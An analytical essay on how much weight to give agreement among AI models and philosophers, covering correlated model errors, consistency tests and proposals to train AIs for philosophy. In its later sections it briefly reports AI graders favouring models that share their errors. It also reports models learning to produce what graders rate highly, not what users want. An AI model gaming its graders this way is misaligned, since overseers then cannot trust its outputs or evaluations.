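Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people who usually disagree. Suppose a philosopher known for doubting machine consciousness has a 10% chance of calling a program conscious if it is, and a 1% chance if it isn't. For an enthusiast, the chances are 90% and 60%. A layperson who thinks the program is 50% likely to be conscious should raise that to 91% if the doubter calls it conscious, but only to 60% if the enthusiast does.

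### When does a second opinion add anything?

Goldman used probability theory to show that a second expert's agreement may add no evidence. The argument uses a likelihood ratio, which is the chance that an expert would assert a claim if it were true, divided by the chance that she would assert it if it were false. If she would assert it 80% of the time when it is true and 20% when it is false, the ratio is 4. Someone who starts at even odds and hears her assert the claim should multiply those odds by 4 to get 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

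If a second expert agrees, the listener multiplies the odds again, this time by

P(second agrees | first asserts the claim and it is true) / P(second agrees | first asserts the claim and it is false).

The result depends on how the second expert came to agree:

| Second expert | Agrees if the claim is true | Agrees if it is false | Ratio | Listener's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent and equally reliable | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |
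| Partly independent | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Mere follower | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |

The follower agrees most often, but his agreement adds no evidence. Even if he repeats the first expert's opinion only 40% of the time, the ratio is still 1 as long as he is just as likely to repeat it when it is false as when it is true. If a fully independent second expert *denies* the claim, the listener's confidence goes back to 50%.

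The fully independent expert in the table is *conditionally* independent of the first. Once we know whether the claim is true, knowing one expert's answer doesn't help us predict the other's. Good experts often agree because they are both right, so we can't conclude from agreement alone that one copied the other.

Goldman describes two ways for one expert to be at least partly independent of another. She may have her own evidence, like a second eyewitness or a scientist who runs a separate experiment. Or she may check the other expert's reasons for flaws he missed, and agree only if she finds none. Philosophers mostly have to rely on the second way, since they can't use experiments to test claims about the ten billion barely happy people.

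Goldman thinks laypeople can often presume some independence among scientists, because scientists criticise one another. But he warns against deciding by numbers alone when experts disagree. A small group may deserve more weight than a large one if its members are more reliable or more independent. He wouldn't tell a layperson to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists.

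### Can followers count as evidence?

Other philosophers think Goldman gives too little weight to followers' agreement. David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that his examples, such as a guru with blind followers, are unconvincing. Followers' reasons for choosing an expert matter. Suppose a thousand careful patients each compared several surgeons and chose the same one. They may now repeat whatever she says about knees, but their choice is some evidence that she is good. A layperson who learns of it might reasonably raise the likelihood ratio from 4 to 6, which would raise their confidence from 80% to 86%.

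Goldman's formula can allow for this, because followers who choose well are more likely to repeat something true. But their choice must reflect the expert's skill at the question being asked. Most of the millions of people who use the same few chatbots probably chose one for its help with emails or code, which is little evidence of how good its judgement is on population ethics.

Coady gives a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts, but he also thinks Goldman's principle points towards something true, which economists study as information cascades. If the first two diners on a street pick the same restaurant, a third may follow them despite having heard that the place next door is better. Everyone after her sees a fuller restaurant and does the same, so forty people can end up eating there because of two people's opinions.

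In 2013 Jennifer Lackey argued that it is hard to define a kind of dependence between people's beliefs that would make the number of people who agree irrelevant. For example, a student who takes her teacher's word may still be ready to stop believing him if he contradicts himself, so her continued trust is weak evidence that he hasn't.

Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, also rejects the idea that an expert's word should replace a layperson's own reasons. That idea would leave a layperson with no basis for choosing between two experts who contradict each other, and it implies that a cult member could be rational to accept whatever the leader says. Lackey would rather treat experts as advisers, whose opinions people weigh along with everything else they know. Treating AIs as advisers also makes it more useful to consult similar ones. The ninth model's verdict may add nothing to the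 first eight, but if its answer includes an objection that the others missed, that objection is just as good as one from an independent source.

In *Belief dependence* (2019), the philosopher Zach Barnett proposes a different test, which is whether one should have expected the experts to agree before hearing their opinions. If their agreement was certain in advance, their shared opinion is worth only as much as one expert's, however many of them there are. This test suits AI well because a user can apply it without knowing whether one model copied another, as long as she knows how often they give the same answer.

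### How many opinions is a crowd worth?

Most dependence is partial, and a formula from statistics shows how much it matters. Suppose *n* advisers each estimate a number, such as the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide, and their errors are equally large on average. Let *r* be the correlation between any two advisers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The average of the estimates is then as accurate as the average of

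*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 advisers count as about 9. At 0.6 they count as fewer than 2, and so would a million, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*. A million copies of the same chatbot are therefore worth little more than one if they all make the same mistakes.

A verdict that something is wrong isn't an estimate of a number, but researchers also use the formula as a rough guide to votes.

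### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Nobody can count mistakes without knowing the right answers, so the best evidence comes from checkable questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how 71 models answered about 14,000 exam questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

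The models may share some errors because some wrong answers tempt everybody, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this by comparing the models with people. Tempting answers can't be the whole explanation, though, because models from the same company had more similar errors than others. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

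Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, after subtracting the agreement the models' accuracy would produce by chance. They also asked nine models to mark other models' answers, and the markers favoured models that made mistakes like their own. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Meta Llama model's. Yet the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test, which has an answer key, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen's 41%. An AI that reviews another AI's philosophy could similarly miss errors it would have made itself.

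Correlated errors can make a panel of models less reliable than the same number of independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as right if it matched what most of 100 people had said. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The majority verdict of nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy should have been right about 94% of the time. The panel's was right 72% of the time, no better than its best member. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

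Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. The correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for the rest. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli had the models reason step by step before answering, their errors became more alike.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a change of company may achieve so little. If two models each accept a false claim with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation *r*, both will accept it with probability

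*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Both will accept 4% of false claims if their errors are independent, 8.2% if their errors have a correlation of 0.26, and 9.8% if the correlation is 0.36. When Gorbett and colleagues read 15 models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26 instead of 0.36, and both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims instead of 9.8%.

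An AI on a panel may also have the right answer without anyone being able to tell which one it is. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Colombian lawyers can look up which models were right, but nobody can do that for 15 answers about digital minds.

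### Do they share opinions as well as mistakes?

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) surveyed eight models from six companies about reality, human nature, knowledge and morality. The survey offers 119 positions, such as that people are basically good or that the universe has a purpose. The models agreed on about half of them. For example, all eight described human nature as both rational and irrational, and society as unjust. They disagreed about whether morality has a transcendent source, and only the two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, favoured the group over the individual.

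There are no human results for that survey, so nobody knows whether eight people would have agreed as often. But the models also took a shorter test on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, which more than 5,000 people had taken. On average, the models' views were bleaker than people's, and they varied less.

Models also seem to agree on reasons more than people do. In the study by Machidon and Centa Strahovnik, the leading models gave more similar moral reasons than the human participants did. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that models asked to pick the important sentences in a text agreed with each other several times more than with human readers. People agree poorly with each other on such tasks, and earlier research found that they even choose differently when they repeat the task.

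The best-known evidence that AI models give similar answers is weaker. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Across a range of open-ended requests, answers from different models were on average 71% to 82% similar, on a scale where unrelated answers scored between 10% and 20%.

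Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request will resemble each other more than answers to different requests. Even answers that expressed different ideas scored above 80% for similarity in 20% to 32% of cases. The original answers did so two or three times as often, so the models may really be too alike, but neither team collected answers from people for comparison. Many human poets also compare time to a river. Using a common metaphor isn't a mistake either, so this research is less informative about advice than the studies of shared errors are.

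### Why are the models so similar?

Developers train their models on much of the same writing because they all use the internet and want the best books and articles. Much of the newer writing online comes from AI models, so one company's model can learn from another's. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and AI-written data as possible causes of similar answers across models, but they didn't test either, partly because companies keep their training secret.

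The training that turns a language model into a chatbot may narrow the range further. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared one of Meta's Llama models before and after this training. The model's answers about whether the world is good, safe and alive moved from within the normal human range to well below it, close to those of the other chatbots. This was only one model, but Goel and colleagues also found that the tendency of more capable models to make similar mistakes was stronger in models with this sort of training.

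Some of the similarity may be harmless, because all models stop making easy mistakes as they improve, and the mistakes that remain may be ones almost anyone would make. But this effect probably explains little of the trend, since Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions.

### Are philosophers any more independent?

Philosophers have a lot in common too. Most of those who write in English read Plato, Kant and Rawls as students, learned to treat reactions to imaginary cases as evidence, and got their jobs from older philosophers who had learned the same things. People who think this method is worthless rarely apply for those jobs. If philosophers' errors had a correlation of 0.3, then by the averaging formula 2,000 philosophers would provide about as much evidence as three independent thinkers, or about ten if the correlation were 0.1. Agreement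 among a large majority of philosophers may therefore be much weaker evidence than it looks.

According to *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, some philosophers argue that a majority can be more reliable than its members, while others reply that philosophers influence each other too much for that. Neither side had estimated how much this influence reduces a majority's reliability. Nobody knows the real figure, because measuring it directly would require knowing which philosophers were wrong on questions nobody can check.

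Kohli gives a rough comparison with ordinary people. On three sets of questions about language and everyday reasoning, ten people counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. The nine models had correlations of 0.33 to 0.39 on the same questions. But the right answer was defined as whatever most people had said, so a mistake shared by most people didn't count as one. This makes people look more independent than they are. The people also weren't philosophers.

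There are other reasons to expect philosophers to be more independent than AIs. They grow up in different families and religions and have thousands of separate careers, whereas a few companies make nearly all the leading models. Philosophers may well share many intuitions, but they can make their names by refuting each other. If one publishes a bad argument about digital minds, a rival has a reason to attack it, and a layperson can read the attack. A chatbot usually has no comparable reason to check what another chatbot told the same user and explain why it was wrong.

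Users can create some of this rivalry themselves. They can paste one model's answer into another and ask for the strongest objection. They can also ask a model what philosophers disagree about, and a good summary will show that a question is disputed, which a single verdict leaves out. But this warning comes from human disagreement, so it depends on people continuing to disagree in print.

### What would it mean if very different AIs agreed?

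Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, suggests looking for convergence between AIs. He thinks that if models with very different ways of reasoning gave similar answers to a philosophical question, that would be evidence that they were tracking the truth. (One version of this, Carl Shulman's plan, would give each AI different rules for forming beliefs.)

Under Goldman's test, agreement on an answer is evidence for it only if that agreement is more likely when the answer is true than when it is false. Suppose five AIs all say that the total view in population ethics is correct, and each answer alone is twice as likely if the view is true as if it is false. If the answers are independent given whether the view is true, someone who started at even odds should now be 97% confident in it. If the other four AIs would have matched the first whether or not the view was true, the same five answers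 should leave her only 67% confident.

Unanimity among many AIs can even be a reason for less confidence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that something in the AIs' shared background, such as a popular argument in their training data, gives them all the same answer, which is equally likely to be right or wrong. Otherwise, each AI independently has an 80% chance of being right. Starting from even odds, one AI's verdict should make a listener 71% confident, and three identical verdicts 77% confident. But ten identical verdicts should leave her only 60% confident, because ten independent AIs would rarely all agree, whereas ten AIs under a shared influence always would. This doesn't apply to questions so easy that independent advisers would nearly always get them right, but few people think questions in population ethics are that easy.

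Agreement among models is stronger evidence when their shared training data favors the opposite conclusion. If models trained mostly on writing that assumes programs can't suffer all concluded that programs can, we couldn't dismiss their agreement as repetition. Pointless agony is surely bad, but the models' agreement on this adds very little to our reasons for believing it, since almost everyone whose writing they learned from thinks so too.

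Even AIs with nothing in common but intelligence might converge on something other than the truth. For instance, they might all prefer simple theories, and the total view is simpler than most of its rivals. If the truth about ethics is complicated, they would agree on a false theory. Adelstein also allows that equally skilled AIs might never converge, because good philosophy can lead to different conclusions from different starting points.

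We can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." If two models accept both, they share at least one error. This test caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. A user could do the same with "Deleting the program is wrong" and "Deleting the program is not wrong." However, two models that shared a consistent but mistaken moral outlook would pass.

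### Could developers make AIs more different?

The easiest way to get a wider range of views from AI is to change its instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts made models' answers more varied. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models a 171-word text about mindfulness and boundless care, more than half of the models' answers to the worldview survey shifted. But changing the instructions doesn't provide more independent judges, because a model that changes its view of reality after one paragraph is probably reflecting the paragraph.

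Developers could go further and train models on writing from different languages, religions or centuries, or use different methods to turn them into chatbots. The two Chinese models' answers favored putting the group first, which suggests that a model's origin can make some difference to its views. But competition pushes companies to copy whatever works, and customers who want help with code have no reason to pay for unusual ethical views.

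A new model adds useful independence only if it is about as reliable as the old ones and wrong about different things. Coin flips are independent of every philosopher's judgment but don't help answer the question, and a developer who lowered the correlation between two models by making one of them worse would gain nothing. According to Kohli, roughly halving the correlation among the nine models, from 0.39 to 0.20, would make them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges instead of 2.2. Developers can measure whether they have lowered the correlation without losing reliability on checkable questions, but on uncheckable ones they can see only that two models disagree, not whether either has become more likely to be right.

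People could also consult both AI models and human experts. Three models with a correlation of 0.39 count as about 1.7 independent judges. If a philosopher is about as reliable as each model and her errors are unrelated to theirs, adding her brings the total to about 2.7, which is more than the total for Kohli's nine models. In practice, the gain would be smaller because she has probably read many of the books the models were trained on, and it would disappear if she got her answer from one of the models.

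## Could an AI earn trust in ways human philosophers cannot?

Researchers can give the same test ten thousand times to a model with no memory of earlier conversations, whereas a philosopher would remember the first attempt. They can also score the model on mathematics, medicine, law and forecasting in the same week, which is more testing than most philosophers would accept.

A defender of AI advice can therefore argue that AI is easier to test than human experts, rather than that it resembles them. The sceptic's fourth premise was that no other evidence about an AI makes up for the lack of a track record on uncheckable questions. Enough testing might supply such evidence.

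### What can repeated questions reveal?

Schwitzgebel and Cushman needed hundreds of philosophers to show that the order of two cases affects their judgments. Some read the cases in one order and others in the reverse order, so the results describe philosophers as a group. A layperson can't use them to learn which of two particular philosophers is more easily swayed. With an AI, researchers can try both orders on the particular model they want to assess.

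The result puts an upper limit on the model's accuracy, even if nobody knows the right answers. If the model answers yes to a question in one order and no in the other, one of those answers is wrong. If this happens on a fraction *f* of yes-or-no questions, its accuracy across both orders can be at most 1 − *f*/2. A model that changes its answer on 30% of questions is therefore right at most 85% of the time. The test sets no lower limit, because a model that never changes its answer could be wrong every time.

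Researchers can also check whether answers to different questions fit together. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, ACCoRD. Suppose one copy of a model gives a 30% chance that the pleading program is conscious, and another copy gives a 40% chance that it is conscious *and* that deleting it is wrong. At least one copy has made a mistake, because the second claim can't be true unless the first is. People make this mistake too. In a 1983 study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people thought a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

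A model wrote the nearly 14,000 such checks in ACCoRD. Cooper and colleagues approved 567 of them by hand and used only those to score models. In August 2026, even the best models still fell well short of full consistency.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) proposes checking whether a model uses a concept the same way when it writes an example as when it judges one. For example, a researcher could ask a model to describe someone who is wronged but not harmed, then show it the description in a new conversation and ask whether the person was harmed. The model's score is the proportion of cases in which its description and its judgment agree. Philosophers look for the same kind of inconsistency in each other's arguments, but they can't repeat this test on a colleague a thousand times.

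Cooper and colleagues say that people shouldn't by default trust a model's reasoning about a set of questions if its answers to them are inconsistent. But consistency is a much weaker reason to trust a model, since an AI could hold either the average view or the total view without contradicting itself. Bentham's Bulldog (Adelstein) makes the related point that reasoning in general may only make an AI's beliefs more coherent, without correcting its wrong starting points.

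### Could a competition find the best philosopher?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, has a plan that would test more than consistency. Adelstein, who describes it in his essay, thinks it is arguably the most promising way to get AIs that can do philosophy. It has four steps:

1. Developers train several superintelligent AIs with different rules of reasoning. One might rely on intuitions about particular cases and another on general principles. One might accept a complicated theory to fit the data better, while another prefers a simple theory.
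2. The AIs compete on questions whose answers people can check, in subjects such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. People put the uncheckable questions to the winners.
4. People trust the winners' answers, perhaps combining several so that one AI's quirks matter less.

Developers could train AIs to follow assigned rules of reasoning and then rank them by their forecasts, but nobody could raise and rank human philosophers this way. The AIs that forecast best would have an excellent track record in subjects other than philosophy, so the plan depends on whether their skill transfers to philosophy.

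Suppose the winning method is right about uncheckable questions 90% of the time if its skill transfers and 50% of the time if it doesn't. If transfer is as likely as not, the chance that any one answer is right is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that deleting the pleading program is wrong should then move to 50% if the winner says it is wrong. Relying on the 70% figure is also risky, because over 100 questions the winner would probably get either about 90 right or about 50, not about 70, and nobody could tell which had happened.

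Winning more competitions wouldn't necessarily help. If the AI would do equally well in mathematics whether or not its skill transferred to ethics, proving another thousand theorems would leave the odds of transfer even and the chance that its next philosophical answer is right at 70%. To raise that chance, researchers need a test that the AI is more likely to pass if its skill transfers. Suppose they test it on a subject very unlike those it won at, where it has an 80% chance of passing if its skill transfers and a 40% chance if not. Passing would raise the chance that its next philosophical answer is right to about 77%, and failing would lower it to 60%.

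Even a fair competition would give no reason to choose between AIs that differ only in their moral starting points. Two AIs could reason about evidence in exactly the same way but disagree about whether adding barely happy people makes the world better. They would predict the same eclipses and prove the same theorems, so they would tie. Adelstein admits that an AI may need the right moral intuitions to reach the right moral view. He hopes that the training that makes an AI superintelligent would also tend to give it accurate intuitions, but the competition couldn't show whether the training had done so.

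One reader of the essay at Forethought objected in a comment that, besides looking at an AI's success in other subjects, we can ask whether its basic rules for doing philosophy seem plausible in themselves. Someone replied that we could also test AIs on philosophical questions whose answers we are confident we know. The reader answered that this seems to avoid the question of how to decide which answers are right. Easy questions, such as whether pointless agony is bad, also wouldn't separate good AIs from bad ones.

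Developers could give an AI a harder test, one no living philosopher could take, by training it only on writing from before 1780 and asking whether the law should punish sex between men. If it concluded, as Bentham did, that the law should not, and did equally well on many other questions where moral opinion later changed, it would have something closer to a track record in ethics than any philosopher has. But only people who share the later opinions would accept the results, and there may not be enough old writing to train a capable model.

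### Does philosophy need methods of its own?

An AI's skill at science is more likely to transfer to philosophy if philosophers and scientists work in similar ways. Timothy Williamson thinks they do, and *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* points out that his view implies AIs able to take over scientists' work could take over philosophers' work too. Williamson also thinks philosophy advances through many small contributions rather than through rare visionaries. If he's right, many copies of an AI could work on different parts of a problem at once.

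The post's author still thinks Wei Dai is more likely to be right. In 2023 Wei Dai wrote that we understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the methods humans use in the two don't look very similar. He found it suspicious that the same AI methods would suit both. A commenter on the post added that people have imperfect formal theories of ideal reasoning in science and mathematics, but nothing remotely like them for philosophy. That difference needs explaining if philosophy is just another science.

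The result depends heavily on this dispute. Someone persuaded by Williamson might put the chance of transfer at 80%, which would make each of the winner's answers 82% likely to be right. Someone persuaded by Wei Dai might put it at 20%, which would lower that figure to 58%.

Even if Williamson is right, skill in mathematics may not transfer to ethics. He thinks philosophy differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other, but they differ enough that a brilliant mathematician can be a poor kidney specialist.

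### Has AI's skill in mathematics transferred?

AI now has a very strong record in mathematics. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems. The model has also helped solve long-standing open problems. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

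AI is also good at choosing experiments when it can see the results, but someone thinking about population ethics never gets results to learn from. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models and human experts worked on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments, a separate AI agent coded and ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt at each task, though the true figure could plausibly be from 1.15 to 4.37.

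*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models without giving them any such feedback. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher felt strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. They then tested whether models preferred the same one.

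The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs of proposals. Others scored as low as 41%, and guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Models that were more sensitive to the order tended to agree with the researchers less, so a consistency test can provide some evidence about a model's judgment.

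Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by 10 points, so a score slightly below 50% doesn't prove that a model's taste is opposite to the experts'.

Models that excel at mathematics did not comfortably beat a coin toss on this test, which is a warning that skill in one field may not transfer to another. The test is also easier to check than ethics, since someone could carry out two of the proposed projects and compare what they learned. But part of the problem may be fixable. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were told not to focus on this. On the 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers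 69% of the time.

The researchers' own preferences are an uncertain standard. Before discussion, they agreed about which proposal was better only 53% of the time. They sometimes disagreed because one had misread a proposal, but often because they expected different results or weighed importance and novelty differently. One commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

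If the researchers are equally reliable and make independent mistakes, then by the formula for how often a person agrees with an adviser, 77% agreement means each is right about 87% of the time. Even a perfect judge would match only 87% of their choices, and Fable 5's score of 60% would mean it was right about 64% of the time. The 53% agreement before discussion would mean each researcher was right only about 62% of the time, though many of those comparisons were between proposals of similar quality. But if the researchers all overrate the same fashionable methods, their mistakes aren't independent, and they could agree often and still be wrong.

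Other tests have similar problems. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled a much larger collection of 1,099 machine-learning proposals for *SoundnessBench*, but its labels also come from human opinion, since they are based on conference reviewers' scores. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes an attempt to compare models' judgments with how quickly papers gained citations. Citations are easy to count, but they partly measure popularity.

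Models can also be uneven at more ordinary work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI ability.

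Even within one branch of philosophy, being good at checkable questions may not be enough to settle the others. Cooper and colleagues wrote 407 questions about decision theory, the study of rational choice, that they think have correct answers. Fable 5 got 98% of them right. They wrote another 130 about attitudes, including some about Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Epoch AI explains that the attitude questions don't count towards the score because they have no objectively correct answers. Philosophers who understand Newcomb's problem well still disagree about whether to take both boxes.

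### Can a grader recognise better philosophy than her own?

Adelstein also proposes an "escalating ladder" that starts with philosophy itself. Philosophers first grade AIs' philosophical work, and developers modify the AIs to earn better grades. If the philosophers can recognise work slightly better than their own, the AIs should become slightly better than most philosophers. Those AIs then grade the next generation, and the process repeats for as long as each generation can recognise philosophy better than its own. At every stage, the graders reward good reasoning and try to ignore whether they agree with the conclusion.

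Adelstein thinks this could work because good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce. His example is Derek Parfit, whose work shaped modern population ethics. Many people can see that Parfit was a very good philosopher, though few can match him. Another reader at Forethought said it was not at all obvious that recognising good philosophy is easier. Parfit's readers also usually know he is famous, which makes his quality easier to recognise than an unknown AI's.

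There is better evidence that people can grade an argument without settling the question it is about. For Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, experts rated objections to arguments about subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics. One of the arguments tries to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts:

1. Aunt Dahlia thinks that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
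2. Whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

Objecting that the first premise already contains an "ought" fails, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. A better objection is that the second premise makes a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. Three experts scored the bad objection 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1 for strength and gave the better one full marks. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the bad objection 0.9. Readers can see that the model was wrong without having a view about whom Bertie should marry.

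Models have since improved at this. By August 2026 the collection contained 1,461 objections, and ratings of them made up most of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Scores on the index have risen steadily since late 2024. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, and Cooper and colleagues think the highest achievable score is about 91, partly because human ratings are noisy. But Opus 5 performed near chance on the research proposals in TASTE, so a model can be fairly good at judging arguments without being good at judging which research to do.

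Cooper and colleagues have also tried something like the ladder's second step. One model writes a new objection, and another grades it after seeing three objections that humans have already rated. They found these grades fairly accurate. However, Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections, and more than half have no second rating, so a ladder built on these ratings would begin largely with one person's judgment.

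A small bias in the first generation of graders could grow with each later generation. Suppose philosophers slightly prefer arguments that support the average view in population ethics, and training on their grades doubles the odds that an AI will defend that view. If each generation of graders has the same preference, the odds double each time. After five generations, even odds would become 32 to 1, or a 97% chance that the AI defends the average view. The AIs might be improving at everything else, so their rising grades wouldn't reveal the problem. A runaway echo chamber can form in a similar way, even if every grader is honest.

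Telling graders to ignore conclusions may not prevent this. Adelstein accepts that a conclusion as wrong as "the Earth is flat" is evidence of bad reasoning. Some philosophers feel almost as sure that ten billion barely happy people can't be better than ten million very happy ones. They could mark down an argument for the total view as bad reasoning even if they couldn't find a mistake in it.

AIs may also learn to impress graders without doing better philosophy. A commenter on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* thought ordinary training with human grades might solve the problem and that people would easily notice if AIs were bad at philosophy. Wei Dai worried that AIs would be optimised for persuasion and that humans wouldn't know how to resist bad but persuasive philosophical arguments. This could also happen when the graders are AIs. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is already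 very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even if it isn't what the user intended.

Adelstein suggests building several ladders and checking whether the AIs at the top agree. He hopes a sufficiently competent philosopher could see which moral theory is true, just as anyone competent enough in biology can see that evolution is true. But biologists came to agree on evolution with the help of fossils and experiments.

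Philosophers could test the AI graders by planting mistakes in good arguments. A grader that overlooked them, as Opus 4 overlooked the flaw in the objection about Aunt Dahlia, wouldn't be ready to train the next generation. Philosophers could repeat this test at each step, but they could only plant mistakes they understood. The ladder is supposed to produce AIs that can find mistakes no philosopher has noticed, and philosophers couldn't directly test a grader on those.
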